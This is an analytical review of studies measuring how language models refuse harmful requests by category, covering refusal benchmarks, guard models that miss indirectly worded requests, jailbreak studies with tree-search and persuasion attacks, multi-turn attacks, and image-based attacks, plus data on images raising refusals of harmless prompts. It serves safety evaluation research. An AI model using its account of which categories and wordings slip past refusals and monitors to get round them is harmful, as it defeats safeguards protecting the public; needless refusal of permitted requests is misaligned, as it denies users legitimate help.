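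Short, plain prompts give a cleaner comparison, but this test used far fewer prompts. Li and colleagues took 200 from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test set, and from records of real chatbot conversations. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response gave the user what they asked for, and it agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 examples. The table shows how often models did not comply in five of the 14 categories. The averages weight the 16 model entries equally.

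| Category | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 95% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Intellectual property | about 84% | 100% | 100% | 56% | 70% |
| Non-violent crimes | about 80% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | about 71% | 50% | 89% | 75% | 57% |
| Specialised advice | 47% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| All 14 categories | about 79% | 88% | 88% | 61% | 64% |

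The prompts are sorted by the Llama Guard 3 taxonomy, so arson, phishing and counterfeit money would all come under non-violent crimes. Models refused this class about as often as harmful requests overall. This is some evidence against all three being weak spots, but not much, because the class has only ten prompts and they may not cover any of the three. Fake branded goods might come under intellectual property, which models refused slightly more often than average.

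The gap between violent and non-violent crime appears here too, averaging about 15 points and ranging from zero for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B to 35 points for Qwen3-32B. With so few prompts, a single response can change a model's rate in either class by eight to ten points, so the ranking of individual models means little.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which did not comply with 79% of the short prompts but gave safe responses to only 57% of the requests based on court cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 92% and 83% to 85%. The topics and judges differ, so the studies don't isolate the effect of wording. Still, tests made up of short, openly harmful prompts probably understate how often a model will help someone who describes a situation and asks for advice.

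### The weapons result for Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 refused every violent-crime prompt but only half of those on indiscriminate weapons, with and without its reasoning mode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused half of the indiscriminate-weapons prompts. This seems surprising at first, since Anthropic's usage policy names such weapons.

The weapons class had only ten prompts, and the percentages leave out any request that Anthropic's service blocked before the model could reply. For each version of Opus 4.6, the service blocked six of the 200 prompts, but the published results don't show how many of the six were about weapons. If none were, Opus refused five of the ten weapons requests and answered five; if all six were, it refused two of the remaining four and answered two. Opus therefore answered between 20% and 50% of the weapons requests. Even if no weapons prompts were blocked, the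 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from about 24% to 76%.

The judge also failed to classify some of the weapons responses. Qwen3-32B had three unclassified responses in total, and none were blocked by a service. Its 57% refusal rate on weapons must be four out of seven, so all three unclassified responses were in this class. It could have answered anywhere from three to six of the ten weapons requests.

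It's also unclear how harmful the ten prompts were. Li and colleagues kept only prompts that Llama Guard 3 had labelled unsafe, but they did not grade how dangerous a full answer would be. Their judge measured whether a response completed the task, not whether it could hurt anyone, so a complete but fairly harmless answer to a vague question about a chemical would count as full compliance. Answers like that seem a more likely explanation than Opus 4.6 refusing every request about violent crime but giving real help with half of the requests about weapons of mass harm.

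The weapons class covers weapons of mass harm, not firearms, so the 50% figure doesn't apply to guns. Not all models share the weakness. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B refused every weapons request that the judge could classify, while Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode refused only 38%.

### What guard models add

A chat model's refusals matter less if a guard model catches the harmful requests the chat model would answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tested this with four guard models that read the text of a request. The study set each guard to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts, then measured how many of the harmful requests Gemma refused, and how many of those it answered, the guard flagged.

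| Guard model | Indirect, refused | Indirect, answered | Direct, refused | Direct, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 83% | 35% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 78% | 39% |

Every guard flagged a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. This matters because flagging a request that Gemma would refuse anyway prevents nothing. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of all the direct requests but only 35% of those that Gemma answered.

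Guards still help with direct requests. Gemma answered 71 of these (11% of the total). WildGuard would have stopped about 52 of the 71, leaving 19 (3%), while Llama Guard 3 would have left about 46 (7%). Guards protect much less against indirect wording. Llama Guard 3 would have stopped only about 14 of the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered, and gpt-oss-safeguard, the best guard, would have let through about 153.

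Even when set strictly enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, far too many for most products, the guards passed more than a third of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. Three monitors that used Gemma's internal activity instead of the text had the same weakness. Combining monitors helped little, because they tended to miss the same requests.

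The study traces the shared weakness to bluntness, which both the chat model and the guards treat as a sign of harm. One experiment shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activity to resemble its response to blunt wording, without changing the text of the indirect requests. The share of these requests flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. A shift calculated from harmless requests, which could not have carried information about harm, raised the share to 96%. The experiment covers only one guard, but it fits the results for the other three.

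A guard is unlikely to make up for a category that the chat model handles badly. In all eight categories, the four guards taken together were more likely to flag requests that Gemma refused than requests it answered. The ratio was 1.84 for violence and weapons and 1.27 for fraud. The difference was smaller for fraud, but the guards still flagged fraud requests less often when Gemma had answered them, which is when a guard is needed.

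### How strong the evidence is for each category

For **phishing**, there is reasonable evidence that at least one model is weak on the broader fraud category when requests are worded indirectly, but none of these larger studies gives a rate for phishing itself. Reuters tested leading chatbots in 2025 on phishing emails aimed at older people, which is much closer to the actual crime than a general fraud score. But a test of phishing alone can't show that models refuse it less often than other harms. Li and colleagues print one relevant exchange, in which Claude 3 Haiku refused to write a fake login page, but that is a single response from a 2024 model.

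The evidence on **weapons** is mixed, and none of it shows how often models answer plain requests about firearms or other conventional weapons. Gemma's result is an average that combines weapons with other violence, and the low refusal rate for Opus 4.6 concerns weapons of mass harm. The court-case study gives a faint hint that models help more with weapons offences. Models gave roughly 5 to 12 points more help with crimes against society than with crimes against people or property, and the FBI's classification, which the study used for its American cases, counts weapons offences as crimes against society. But that group also includes drugs and gambling, which Wang and colleagues name among the offences where models did worst.

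There is no rate for **arson**. The safety-monitor study uses arson as an example of blunt wording in its instructions to the rewriting model but does not report it separately. The court cases don't settle the matter either. American crime statistics count arson as a crime against property, whereas Chinese law treats it as a crime against public safety, so the two halves of that study may place it in different broad groups. Arson can carry a long sentence, which in the Chinese cases went with safer responses, and this is, if anything, a reason to expect models to refuse arson requests more often than petty fraud.

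There is no figure for how often models answer plain requests about counterfeiting either, whether of money, documents or goods. Wang and colleagues single out harbouring offenders, drugs, smuggling, disorderly conduct and illegal gambling for low safety in both countries. Some smuggling cases may involve fake goods, but hiding a shipment from customs is a different task from making a convincing copy, and a model could easily treat the two differently.

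## What adversarial tests show, by category and by model version

Adversarial tests measure how often a model that refuses a plain request, such as one for a phishing email, complies after someone rewords it. In the results so far, the weakest category usually differs from one model to the next, and a new version can remove one weakness while adding another. These results mostly don't fit the explanation that a category is weak because the model had little safety training on it. If that were the cause, attacks should expose the same weakness as plain requests do, and expose it again in the next version.

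### Three Anthropic models under attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, gives the most detailed breakdown. In text-only tests, Franco attacked the Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The requests fall into 10 categories and 55 subcategories, with 28 to 599 requests in each subcategory.

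Franco used four kinds of attack:

- Tree search tries several rewordings, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones in light of the target's replies.
- Iterative refinement reworks a prompt after each refusal.
- Persuasion rewords the request once, for example with an appeal to authority, and does not react to the reply.
- Fixed templates wrap the request in a ready-made disguise, such as an encoding.

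Tree search worked best, succeeding on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Success rates for persuasion varied much more between the models, at 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6% respectively. Fixed templates succeeded only 97 times in nearly 94,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was not tested with templates or iterative refinement, so all three models can be compared only on tree search and persuasion.

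An automated scorer flagged apparent successes during the attack. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged responses, and a response counted as harmful only if at least four judges confirmed it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the responses it reviewed, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%. Because Gemini did not confirm most responses, most could count as harmful only if all four other judges confirmed them.

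### Which categories gave way

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with tree search and persuasion pooled. The rates follow from the counts that Franco published.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
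| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| All categories | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

No category is worse than average for all three models. Child safety comes closest, as the worst category for both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but it is better than average for Fable 5.1. The order of the ten categories is only weakly correlated between models, with rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.36 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). With ten categories, correlations that small could easily be chance. Privacy, intellectual property and physical safety are better than average for every model, although physical safety is only slightly better for Fable 5.1.

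The worst category also depends on the attack, so testers who use different attacks can identify different gaps. Opus 4.8 did worst on child safety under tree search (18.6%) but on cybersecurity under persuasion (7.0%). Fable 5.1 did worst on hate and harassment under tree search (13.9%) but on criminal and economic requests under persuasion (15.7%).

The subcategories differ even more. Phishing and ransomware attempts, which Franco counts together, succeeded 26.7% of the time against Opus 4.8, nearly three times the rate for cybersecurity as a whole. Only three succeeded against Fable 5, and none against Fable 5.1. Attempts to get help developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model.

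The 26.7% rate for phishing and ransomware is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if this were the smallest subcategory, with 28 requests and 56 attempts, the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 40%, well above the model's average of 5.8%. But the rate for phishing alone is unknown, because the study doesn't say how the requests divide between the two, and the one example Franco prints from this subcategory concerns ransomware. The 26.7% is also weak evidence of how the model handles plain requests, since none of the five printed examples of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 worked when stated plainly.

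Fable 5.1 had different weak points. Attacks succeeded in 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation, the highest rate in the study, and in 31.7% of those involving white-collar crime. Franco describes these as subjects where a plausible professional reason helps an attack succeed, such as a compliance team's wish to model fraud. Fable 5's main weakness was misinformation, at 21.7%, the highest rate of the three models on that subject.

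Weapons, arson and counterfeiting have no subcategories of their own. A request about firearms or arson could be filed under dangerous instructions, physical harm or illegal activity, and one about counterfeiting under fraud, economic crime or trademark misuse. Phishing has its own subcategory, but some phishing requests may be filed under fraud and scams instead.

### How the counting changes the ranking

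Franco kept every judge's verdict, so the results can be recalculated under stricter and looser rules. The table combines the results for tree search and persuasion except where one is named.

| What counts as a success | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 judges says harmful | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 (the study's rule) | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
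| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| At least 4 of 5, tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| At least 4 of 5, persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two judges are enough to count a response as harmful, and much better if all five must agree. All five judges agreed on about 13% of the Opus 4.8 responses that at least one judge called harmful, compared with 41% for Fable 5.1.

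The threshold may also affect how the categories compare. Opus 4.8 failed mostly on technical subjects and Fable 5.1 mostly on social ones. One possible explanation is that judges disagree more about whether a technical answer is dangerous. If so, requiring a unanimous verdict would lower the 26.7% rate for phishing and ransomware by more than it would lower the 45.6% rate for psychological manipulation. This is a guess, because Franco reports the threshold's effect only on the overall rates.

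The last two rows exclude attempts that drew an empty reply. Opus 4.8 returned text on 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 on 76% and Fable 5 on 56%. Excluding empty replies removes most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search, but the difference under persuasion remains.

Empty replies could also explain part of the category pattern. If they were concentrated in cybersecurity, for instance because a filter stopped those prompts, the near-zero rates for the Fable models would be due as much to the filter as to the models' own refusals.

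The attacker also changed. One uncensored open model wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one wrote those on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should raise all success rates about evenly, but child-safety successes under tree search fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, which is good evidence that the target changed too. Still, a new attacker could easily be better at some subjects than at others, so it may account for part of Fable 5.1's high rates on manipulation and white-collar crime. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them, and the fall in phishing and ransomware is just as clear there.

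The scorer that steered the tree search also changed. For Fable 5.1, the attacker model scored the responses, and the panel confirmed 94% of those it flagged, compared with 54% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Fable 5. Given that high rate, the scorer probably flagged only the clearer cases and may have missed harmful responses that the panel never saw. The published tree-search rate could therefore understate the true rate more for Fable 5.1 than for the others.

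### The weakest category depends on the model

Mazeika and colleagues had already found in 2024 that models fail in different places, when they tested 33 models with 18 attack methods. Averaged over the open models, attack success rates were similar in every category except copyright, where a stricter test of success kept the rate low. But individual models differed widely. Llama 2 and the GPT models were weakest on misinformation, while Baichuan 2 and Starling, two other open models, were weakest on the category that combines chemical and biological weapons with illegal drugs.

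In the same study, attacks had similar overall success rates against models of different sizes in one family, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but very different rates across families. This suggests that robustness depends more on training data and methods than on size. Developers usually change these between generations, so the weak categories might change too.

Mitra's study of four Gemma generations shows that they do. The table gives the attack success rate in each category, averaged over three runs of the search for attacks.

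| Category | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Illegal activities | 9.3% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| General harm | 26.4% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Harassment | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

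Cybercrime was the worst category for the first three Gemma generations, but Gemma 4's failure rate there is near zero. It is also near zero for illegal activities, chemical and biological weapons, general harm, and harassment, though no generation did badly on harassment. Misinformation, a minor problem in Gemma 1, is the main one in Gemma 4. Together with copyright, it accounts for almost all of Gemma 4's low overall failure rate of 12.3%.

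These percentages measure the share of attacks that worked, not the share of harmful requests that got an answer. For each category, the search keeps the strongest attack it finds for each of the 36 combinations of six attack strategies and six ways of encoding the text. A rate of 52.8% means that, on average, about 19 of the 36 attacks worked. Several of those can start from the same harmful request, so a high rate may mean that many combinations work for a few requests.

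Success rates also varied a great deal between runs. The standard deviation for misinformation in Gemma 4 is 30.9 points. For copyright, two runs ended with a success rate of 2.8% (one slot in 36) and the third with 69.4%. In Gemma 2, cybercrime ranged from 11% to 81%. This variation is far too small to explain the drop in cybercrime from 83.3% to 1.9%, but it could explain most of the smaller differences in the table.

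Mitra's check with a larger judge confirmed 18 of 21 harmful labels for cybercrime, six of nine for misinformation and five of ten for copyright. This gives some added confidence in the cybercrime results. Misinformation would still be Gemma 4's worst category even if its rate were a third lower.

A model family can stay weak in a category even when specific attacks stop working. Mitra replayed the attacks found for each generation on the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% drew a harmful response. Cybercrime was still the worst category in Gemma 1, 2 and 3. Blocking prompts that worked on earlier models therefore may not fix the weakness, and a tester who reuses those prompts may wrongly conclude that it is fixed.

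### Attacks spread over several messages

Song and colleagues tested five models with MultiBreak, their set of 10,389 attacks that each run over two to six messages. Phishing and credential theft was among the five categories where attacks succeeded most often, with a pooled success rate of at least 79%. The other four were medical advice, financial advice, computer intrusion and child abuse. Weapons, which MultiBreak combines with banned substances, was not in that group. The lowest rate for any category was 60%, so the weapons rate was between 60% and about 79%.

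The models failed at high rates in every category, and phishing was only somewhat worse than the rest. One reason is that Song and colleagues kept a new attack in the set only if it succeeded in at least 75% of checks on four open models. This selection raises the rate in every category and probably makes the categories look more alike than they are.

Fraud and market deception made up 20.2% of the original harmful requests but only 8.7% of the attacks that survived the selection, which suggests that requests in this broad category were relatively hard to turn into working attacks. Weapons and hazardous substances were unremarkable on this measure, with their share falling slightly from 8.8% to 7.5%. The share for high-risk advice tripled, from 8.2% to 24.8%, and the share for cyber intrusion and malware rose from 10.0% to 16.2%.

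Song and colleagues also tried two defences designed for long conversations. One reduced the overall attack success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 71% to 19%. With defences in place, weapons, fraud and cyber intrusion were among the categories with the fewest successful attacks, while high-risk advice, adult content and harmful speech had the most. Cyber intrusion moved from the worst group to the best, although the prompts were the same. Phishing presumably falls under either fraud or cyber intrusion, both of which were among the best-defended categories.

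The number of messages can also change how the categories rank. Song and colleagues compared single-message and six-message attacks in the five categories where single-message attacks succeeded least often. With six messages, the success rate rose by as much as 44.8 percentage points. Low success rates for single-message attacks are therefore weak evidence that models will resist attacks in the same category during a long conversation.

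Disagreement between judges makes all these comparisons less certain. For one small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83% of the attacks as successful and GPT-4o-mini only 27%. Human reviewers found that Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the DeepSeek model's harmless answers, while GPT-4o-mini had missed most of the harmful ones. Another judge, Qwen3Guard, agreed with GPT-4o-mini 91% of the time about financial theft and economic crimes, but only 22% about unlicensed legal or governance advice. If agreement is also low for medical and financial advice, the high rates there may depend heavily on the choice of judge.

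### Which gaps recur

**Misinformation** comes closest to a gap that recurs across developers and test sets. It was the weakest category for Llama 2 and the GPT models in 2024, and is now the weakest for Gemma 4 and the main weakness of Fable 5. But Gemma 1 was strong in this category. Mitra's attacks also start from the same HarmBench prompts that Mazeika and colleagues used, so the two sets of results are not independent. Misinformation prompts may also be less severe than those in other categories.

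**Cybercrime** is a recurring gap in what models refuse. It appeared in three Gemma generations, in Opus 4.8 and in the models that Song and colleagues tested, but it is nearly absent from Gemma 4 and both Fable models. Two developers have reduced it sharply, which suggests that developers know how to close it.

The evidence on **phishing** is more limited than that on cybercrime. Franco combines phishing with ransomware, and Song and colleagues combine it with credential theft. HarmBench's cybercrime category covers hacking, malware and CAPTCHAs, and its illegal activities category includes fraud and scams, so the Gemma results may include phishing under either category or hardly include it at all. Phishing was probably a shared weakness of some models, including Opus 4.8, but it was not one for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

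Chemical and biological **weapons** don't seem to be a weakness that all models share. Baichuan 2 and Starling did worse in this category than in any other, but every Gemma generation did better than average. *AMT-X* (2026) tested attacks spread over several messages. All six models failed in six of its seven categories, but in the seventh, indiscriminate weapons, GPT-5.2 did not fail. The test used only one representative request per subcategory, so a single refusal made the difference.

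Adversarial tests rarely measure conventional weapons as a separate category. HarmBench groups illegally acquiring a weapon with fraud, theft and violent crime under illegal activities. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reuses 2,622 prompts from MultiBreak, but so few concern weapons and explosives that it merges them into the violence category.

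These tests give no rate for **arson** or **counterfeiting**. The nearest broad categories are mildly reassuring. Rates for physical safety and for intellectual property, which includes trademark misuse, were below average for all three Anthropic models. Rates for illegal activities were below average in three of the four Gemma generations. But the physical safety average could hide an arson gap, just as the cybersecurity average partly hid the phishing and ransomware result for Opus 4.8.

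## What changes when an image is involved

Most of the tests described so far used text alone, although many of the models also accept images. An image can bring harm into a conversation in three ways:

- The image contains harmful text, such as a photographed note that asks for a phishing email.
- The image shows something dangerous, and the text beside it is harmless on its own. Whether "how do I repair this?" is a risky question depends on whether the photo shows a bicycle or a rifle.
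- The user asks for a harmful image, such as a copy of a banknote.

Images make some models easier to mislead and others more cautious. The tests below give no separate compliance rates for firearms, arson, phishing or counterfeiting. But they show that an image can change a model's refusal rate so much that it is unreliable to compare a category tested with images to one tested with text alone.

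### Why refusals learned on text may not carry over

A multimodal chat model converts an image into a series of numerical codes, called visual tokens, and processes them together with the words. One small open model described in *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turns a 256-by-256-pixel image into 64 visual tokens. If most of a model's refusal training consists of typed requests, it has learned to react to typed words. The same request inside a picture reaches the model in another form and may not trigger a refusal, even if the model can read the picture correctly.

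When an image shows a dangerous object and the text is harmless on its own, a model has to connect the two to detect the risk. It may recognise a rifle in a photo and understand a question about repairs, but fail to link them. Training on typed requests does little to teach this, because they usually name the object. A filter that reads only text can't make the link because it doesn't process the image.

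Models may also rely on visual cues that have little to do with the danger. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem in which a red circle on part of a scene led to refusals 73% of the time, compared with 42% for a white circle on the same part.

When the user asks for an image, the harm is in the output. If the wording of the request reveals that harm, a refusal learned on text can still work. Otherwise the system has to predict what the picture will look like and what someone could do with it, or inspect the picture after generating it.

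### The same attacks with and without an image

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) compared text-only and image versions of the same attacks. Van Doren and Ford work at Appen, which supplies data and human ratings to AI developers. A team of 26 experienced testers wrote 363 pairs of prompts. Of the 726 prompts, 334 concerned illegal activities, 256 unethical behaviour and 136 disinformation. All were adversarial, most often using role play, so the results provide little evidence about plain requests.

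Each model received every prompt once. Annotators graded the harm in each response from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), without knowing which model had written it. In the first round, 17 annotators gave 47,408 grades to responses from four models. Appen later sent the same prompts to the models' successors, and 12 annotators gave another 34,848 grades, for a total of 82,256.

| Model | Attack success with image | Attack success, text only | Both formats | Grades of 3 or higher |
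|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% | 19% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% | 27% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% | 19% | 8% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% | 62% | 53% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% | 34% | 27% |

The last column covers both formats and is calculated from the published counts of grades. Appen has published two conflicting sets of success rates for the first round. The table uses the set whose overall rates closely match both the counts of grades and the rates that Van Doren and Ford first reported. The other set gives GPT-4o, for example, 7% with images and 4% without.

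Overall, text-only attacks succeeded slightly more often than attacks with images, at 35% compared with 31%. Van Doren and Ford had expected the opposite. The results varied widely by model. GPT-4o failed more than three times as often on text as on images, while Qwen VL Plus failed about one and a half times as often on images as on text. In three of the four newer models, the two rates were nearly equal.

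The most striking change is the rise on image prompts from 9% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5. The rise is too large to be sampling error, because even if each of the 363 image prompts counts as a single observation, the 95% intervals (about 6% to 12% and 23% to 32%) do not overlap.

It is less clear that GPT-5 is more dangerous. An attack seems to count as successful if an annotator grades it 2 ("mildly harmful") or higher, since applying that threshold to the grade counts reproduces the published rate for seven of the eight models. Grades of 2 rose from 4% of GPT-4o's total to 14% of GPT-5's. Grades of 3 or higher fell from 15% to 13%, and grades of 5 from 5% to 1%. These counts combine both formats, so serious failures may have risen with images and fallen with text.

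The annotators may also explain part of the rise. Appen's combined analysis lists 29 of them, which suggests that no annotator worked on both rounds. The responses they graded also differed. Stock refusals, which leave little to disagree about, accounted for 63% of GPT-4o's grades but only 0.4% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 usually engaged with the request in some harmless way, and annotators could more easily disagree about whether such a reply was slightly harmful. They gave identical grades 62% of the time for GPT-5 and 79% for GPT-4o.

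### How much the image mattered

In 211 of the 363 image prompts, a harmless image accompanied harmful text. A model could refuse these without looking at the image, so they are a weak test of whether refusals carry over from text to images. In the other 152 prompts, the harmful content was in the image. Of these, 89 put harmful text in an image, and 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text.

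Appen's statistical model estimates an attack's chance of success at 18% for harmful text in an image, 20% for a harmful image with harmless text, and 26% for a harmless image with harmful text. The intervals around these estimates overlap widely. The estimates also seem to include the text-only version of each prompt, which makes the three harder to compare. The tactic appears to have mattered more than the placement, with an estimated 32% chance of success for role play and 7% for telling the model to ignore its instructions.

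Appen does not break down its 334 illegal-activity prompts by type of crime. Its published examples touch on arson and explosives, so at least some of the prompts probably do too. Researchers could sort Appen's released sample prompts and responses by crime, but they would need enough examples of each to calculate a useful rate.

In one comparison of broad categories, the odds of a stock refusal were about 3.4 times as high for illegal activities as for disinformation. This fits the results of text-only attacks, where misinformation came closest to being a weakness that models share.

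### What a blank image does

The image version in each of Appen's pairs moves some of the content into a picture and also attaches a file to the request. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the attachment by adding a plain white image to requests without changing their wording. The image contained no information about the request, so it should have made no difference.

They used 100 prompts from OR-Bench, a test set of requests that sound harmful but are not, and 100 from its harmful counterpart. The arrows show the change from attaching the blank image.

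| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

Three of the four models became much more cautious when an image was added. The change mainly affected borderline requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate for completely neutral instructions stayed at 2%. A user who asks a harmless question about privacy or violence may therefore be refused just because they attached a picture.

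The extra caution also prevented some harm, since Claude gave no harmful answers once the image was present. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many borderline requests are really harmful. If π is that share, the blank image breaks even when one harmful answer is *k* times as bad as one mistaken refusal, where

k = ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (rise in mistaken refusals ÷ fall in harmful answers)

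For Claude, the last term is 51 ÷ 18, or about 2.8. If 1% of borderline requests are harmful, *k* is about 280. For GPT-4o mini, the same calculation gives about 670. That might be reasonable for requests about biological weapons, but hardly for requests about fake handbags.

An image can raise refusals even without a company's filter. Zhang and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-VL-8B themselves with no filter, and it refused 51% of the borderline harmless prompts without an image and 83% with one. Pictures with a short caption raised Claude's refusals even more than blank pictures of the same size. Telling Claude to ignore the image helped only a little, and it still refused 52% of the harmless prompts.

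The blank image barely changed how often Gemini 2.5 Flash refused. But with no image attached, an instruction to answer the text and disregard any attached file raised its refusal rate from 14% to 40%. Telling the model to answer the text, without mentioning a file, accounted for about 10 of those 26 percentage points.

Other models became less safe. Pixtral 12B gave harmful answers to 48% of harmful prompts without an image and 81% with a blank one, while its refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, an older open model, harmful answers rose by 39 percentage points. Evaluators therefore have to test each model to find out whether adding an image makes it more or less safe.

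The first 100 harmless prompts covered only deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on three models with 30 prompts from each of ten topics. Refusals rose in all 30 combinations of model and topic, and 26 of the increases remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The topics with the largest increases differed between models.

This could easily distort a comparison of harm categories. If a test set includes photographs with its weapons prompts but presents its phishing prompts as text, Claude might look much stricter on weapons, and Pixtral much weaker, even if neither model treats the two subjects differently. A fair test would use the same format for every category, or at least add a blank image to the text-only prompts. Adding a blank image would also help explain Appen's result for GPT-4o, whose attack success rate was 30% on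 text but 9% with images, because some of that difference could come from the mere presence of an image.

### Harmful text inside an image

Some models recognise harmful text in an image and may refuse even when the user asks for nothing harmful. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) turned 1,200 harmful instructions into images, 100 in each of 12 categories, and asked 18 models only to describe each image. It also included a harmless version of each instruction for comparison.

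GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70% of the images with harmful text but fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. Llama 4 Scout also refused 70% of the harmful images, along with 13% of the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 14% of the harmful images, and GPT-5 and Pixtral 12B each refused about 3%.

These results measure how sensitive models are to harmful text in images, not whether they comply with it. A model with a low refusal rate may still have noticed the harm. The images contained requests for harmful help but no answers, so reading one aloud would not give anyone a method. Refusing to describe such an image could also hurt a user with a good reason to ask, such as someone worried about a message from a friend.

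Ren and colleagues favour responses that describe the image and warn about its content. GPT-5 Nano gave these most often, but only 13% of the time. Its refusal rate was 14.5%, but the two labels overlap, so most of the responses counted as refusals may have been descriptions with a warning. GPT-4.1 gave a description with a warning for only 0.2% of the harmful images, so almost all of the responses in its 70% refusal rate were real refusals.

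Models can also mistake the text in an image for an instruction. In one harmless example, GPT-4.1 tried to follow the text in the picture instead of describing it. The same confusion accounts for most of Llama 4 Scout's failures on harmless images. With harmful text, this confusion could cause a needless refusal or lead the model to follow an instruction that a filter for typed text had not checked.

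Small changes to the picture can change how a model responds. A noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate on harmful images from 70% to 82%. Translating the text into Chinese cut GPT-5 Nano's rate of direct answers from 86% to 62%.

Van Doren and Ford cite work by Derner and Batistič, who found signs that harmful requests succeed considerably more often when they appear as images in languages with little training data. This is compatible with the Chinese result, because Chinese is well represented in training data and describing a harmful request is a different task from answering it. Together, the two findings suggest that English images alone are a poor test of how models handle text in pictures.

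Indiscriminate weapons are one of the 12 categories in DUAL-Bench, but the overall refusal rates combine all 12, so they don't show whether models refuse pictures that mention weapons more often than pictures about fraud. The benchmark follows the MLCommons taxonomy, and neither has a separate category for arson or phishing.

### Harm that depends on the picture

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five chat models on seven sets of prompts that combine text with images. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of safe responses among the five models. The last three sets contain attacks.

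| Test set | How it uses images | Lowest safe rate | Highest safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO | Image and text are harmless apart but unsafe together | 87% | 98% |
| MIS | The risk emerges from several images | 65% | 90% |
| MemeSafetyBench | Memes imply the harm | 55% | 89% |
| USB-SafeBench | Images and text cover a wide range of risks | 64% | 93% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Images are designed to mislead the model | 79% | 95% |
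| JailbreakV-28K | Text attacks adapted for use with images | 56% | 98% |
| VLJailbreakBench | Another model refines the text and image together | 42% | 99% |

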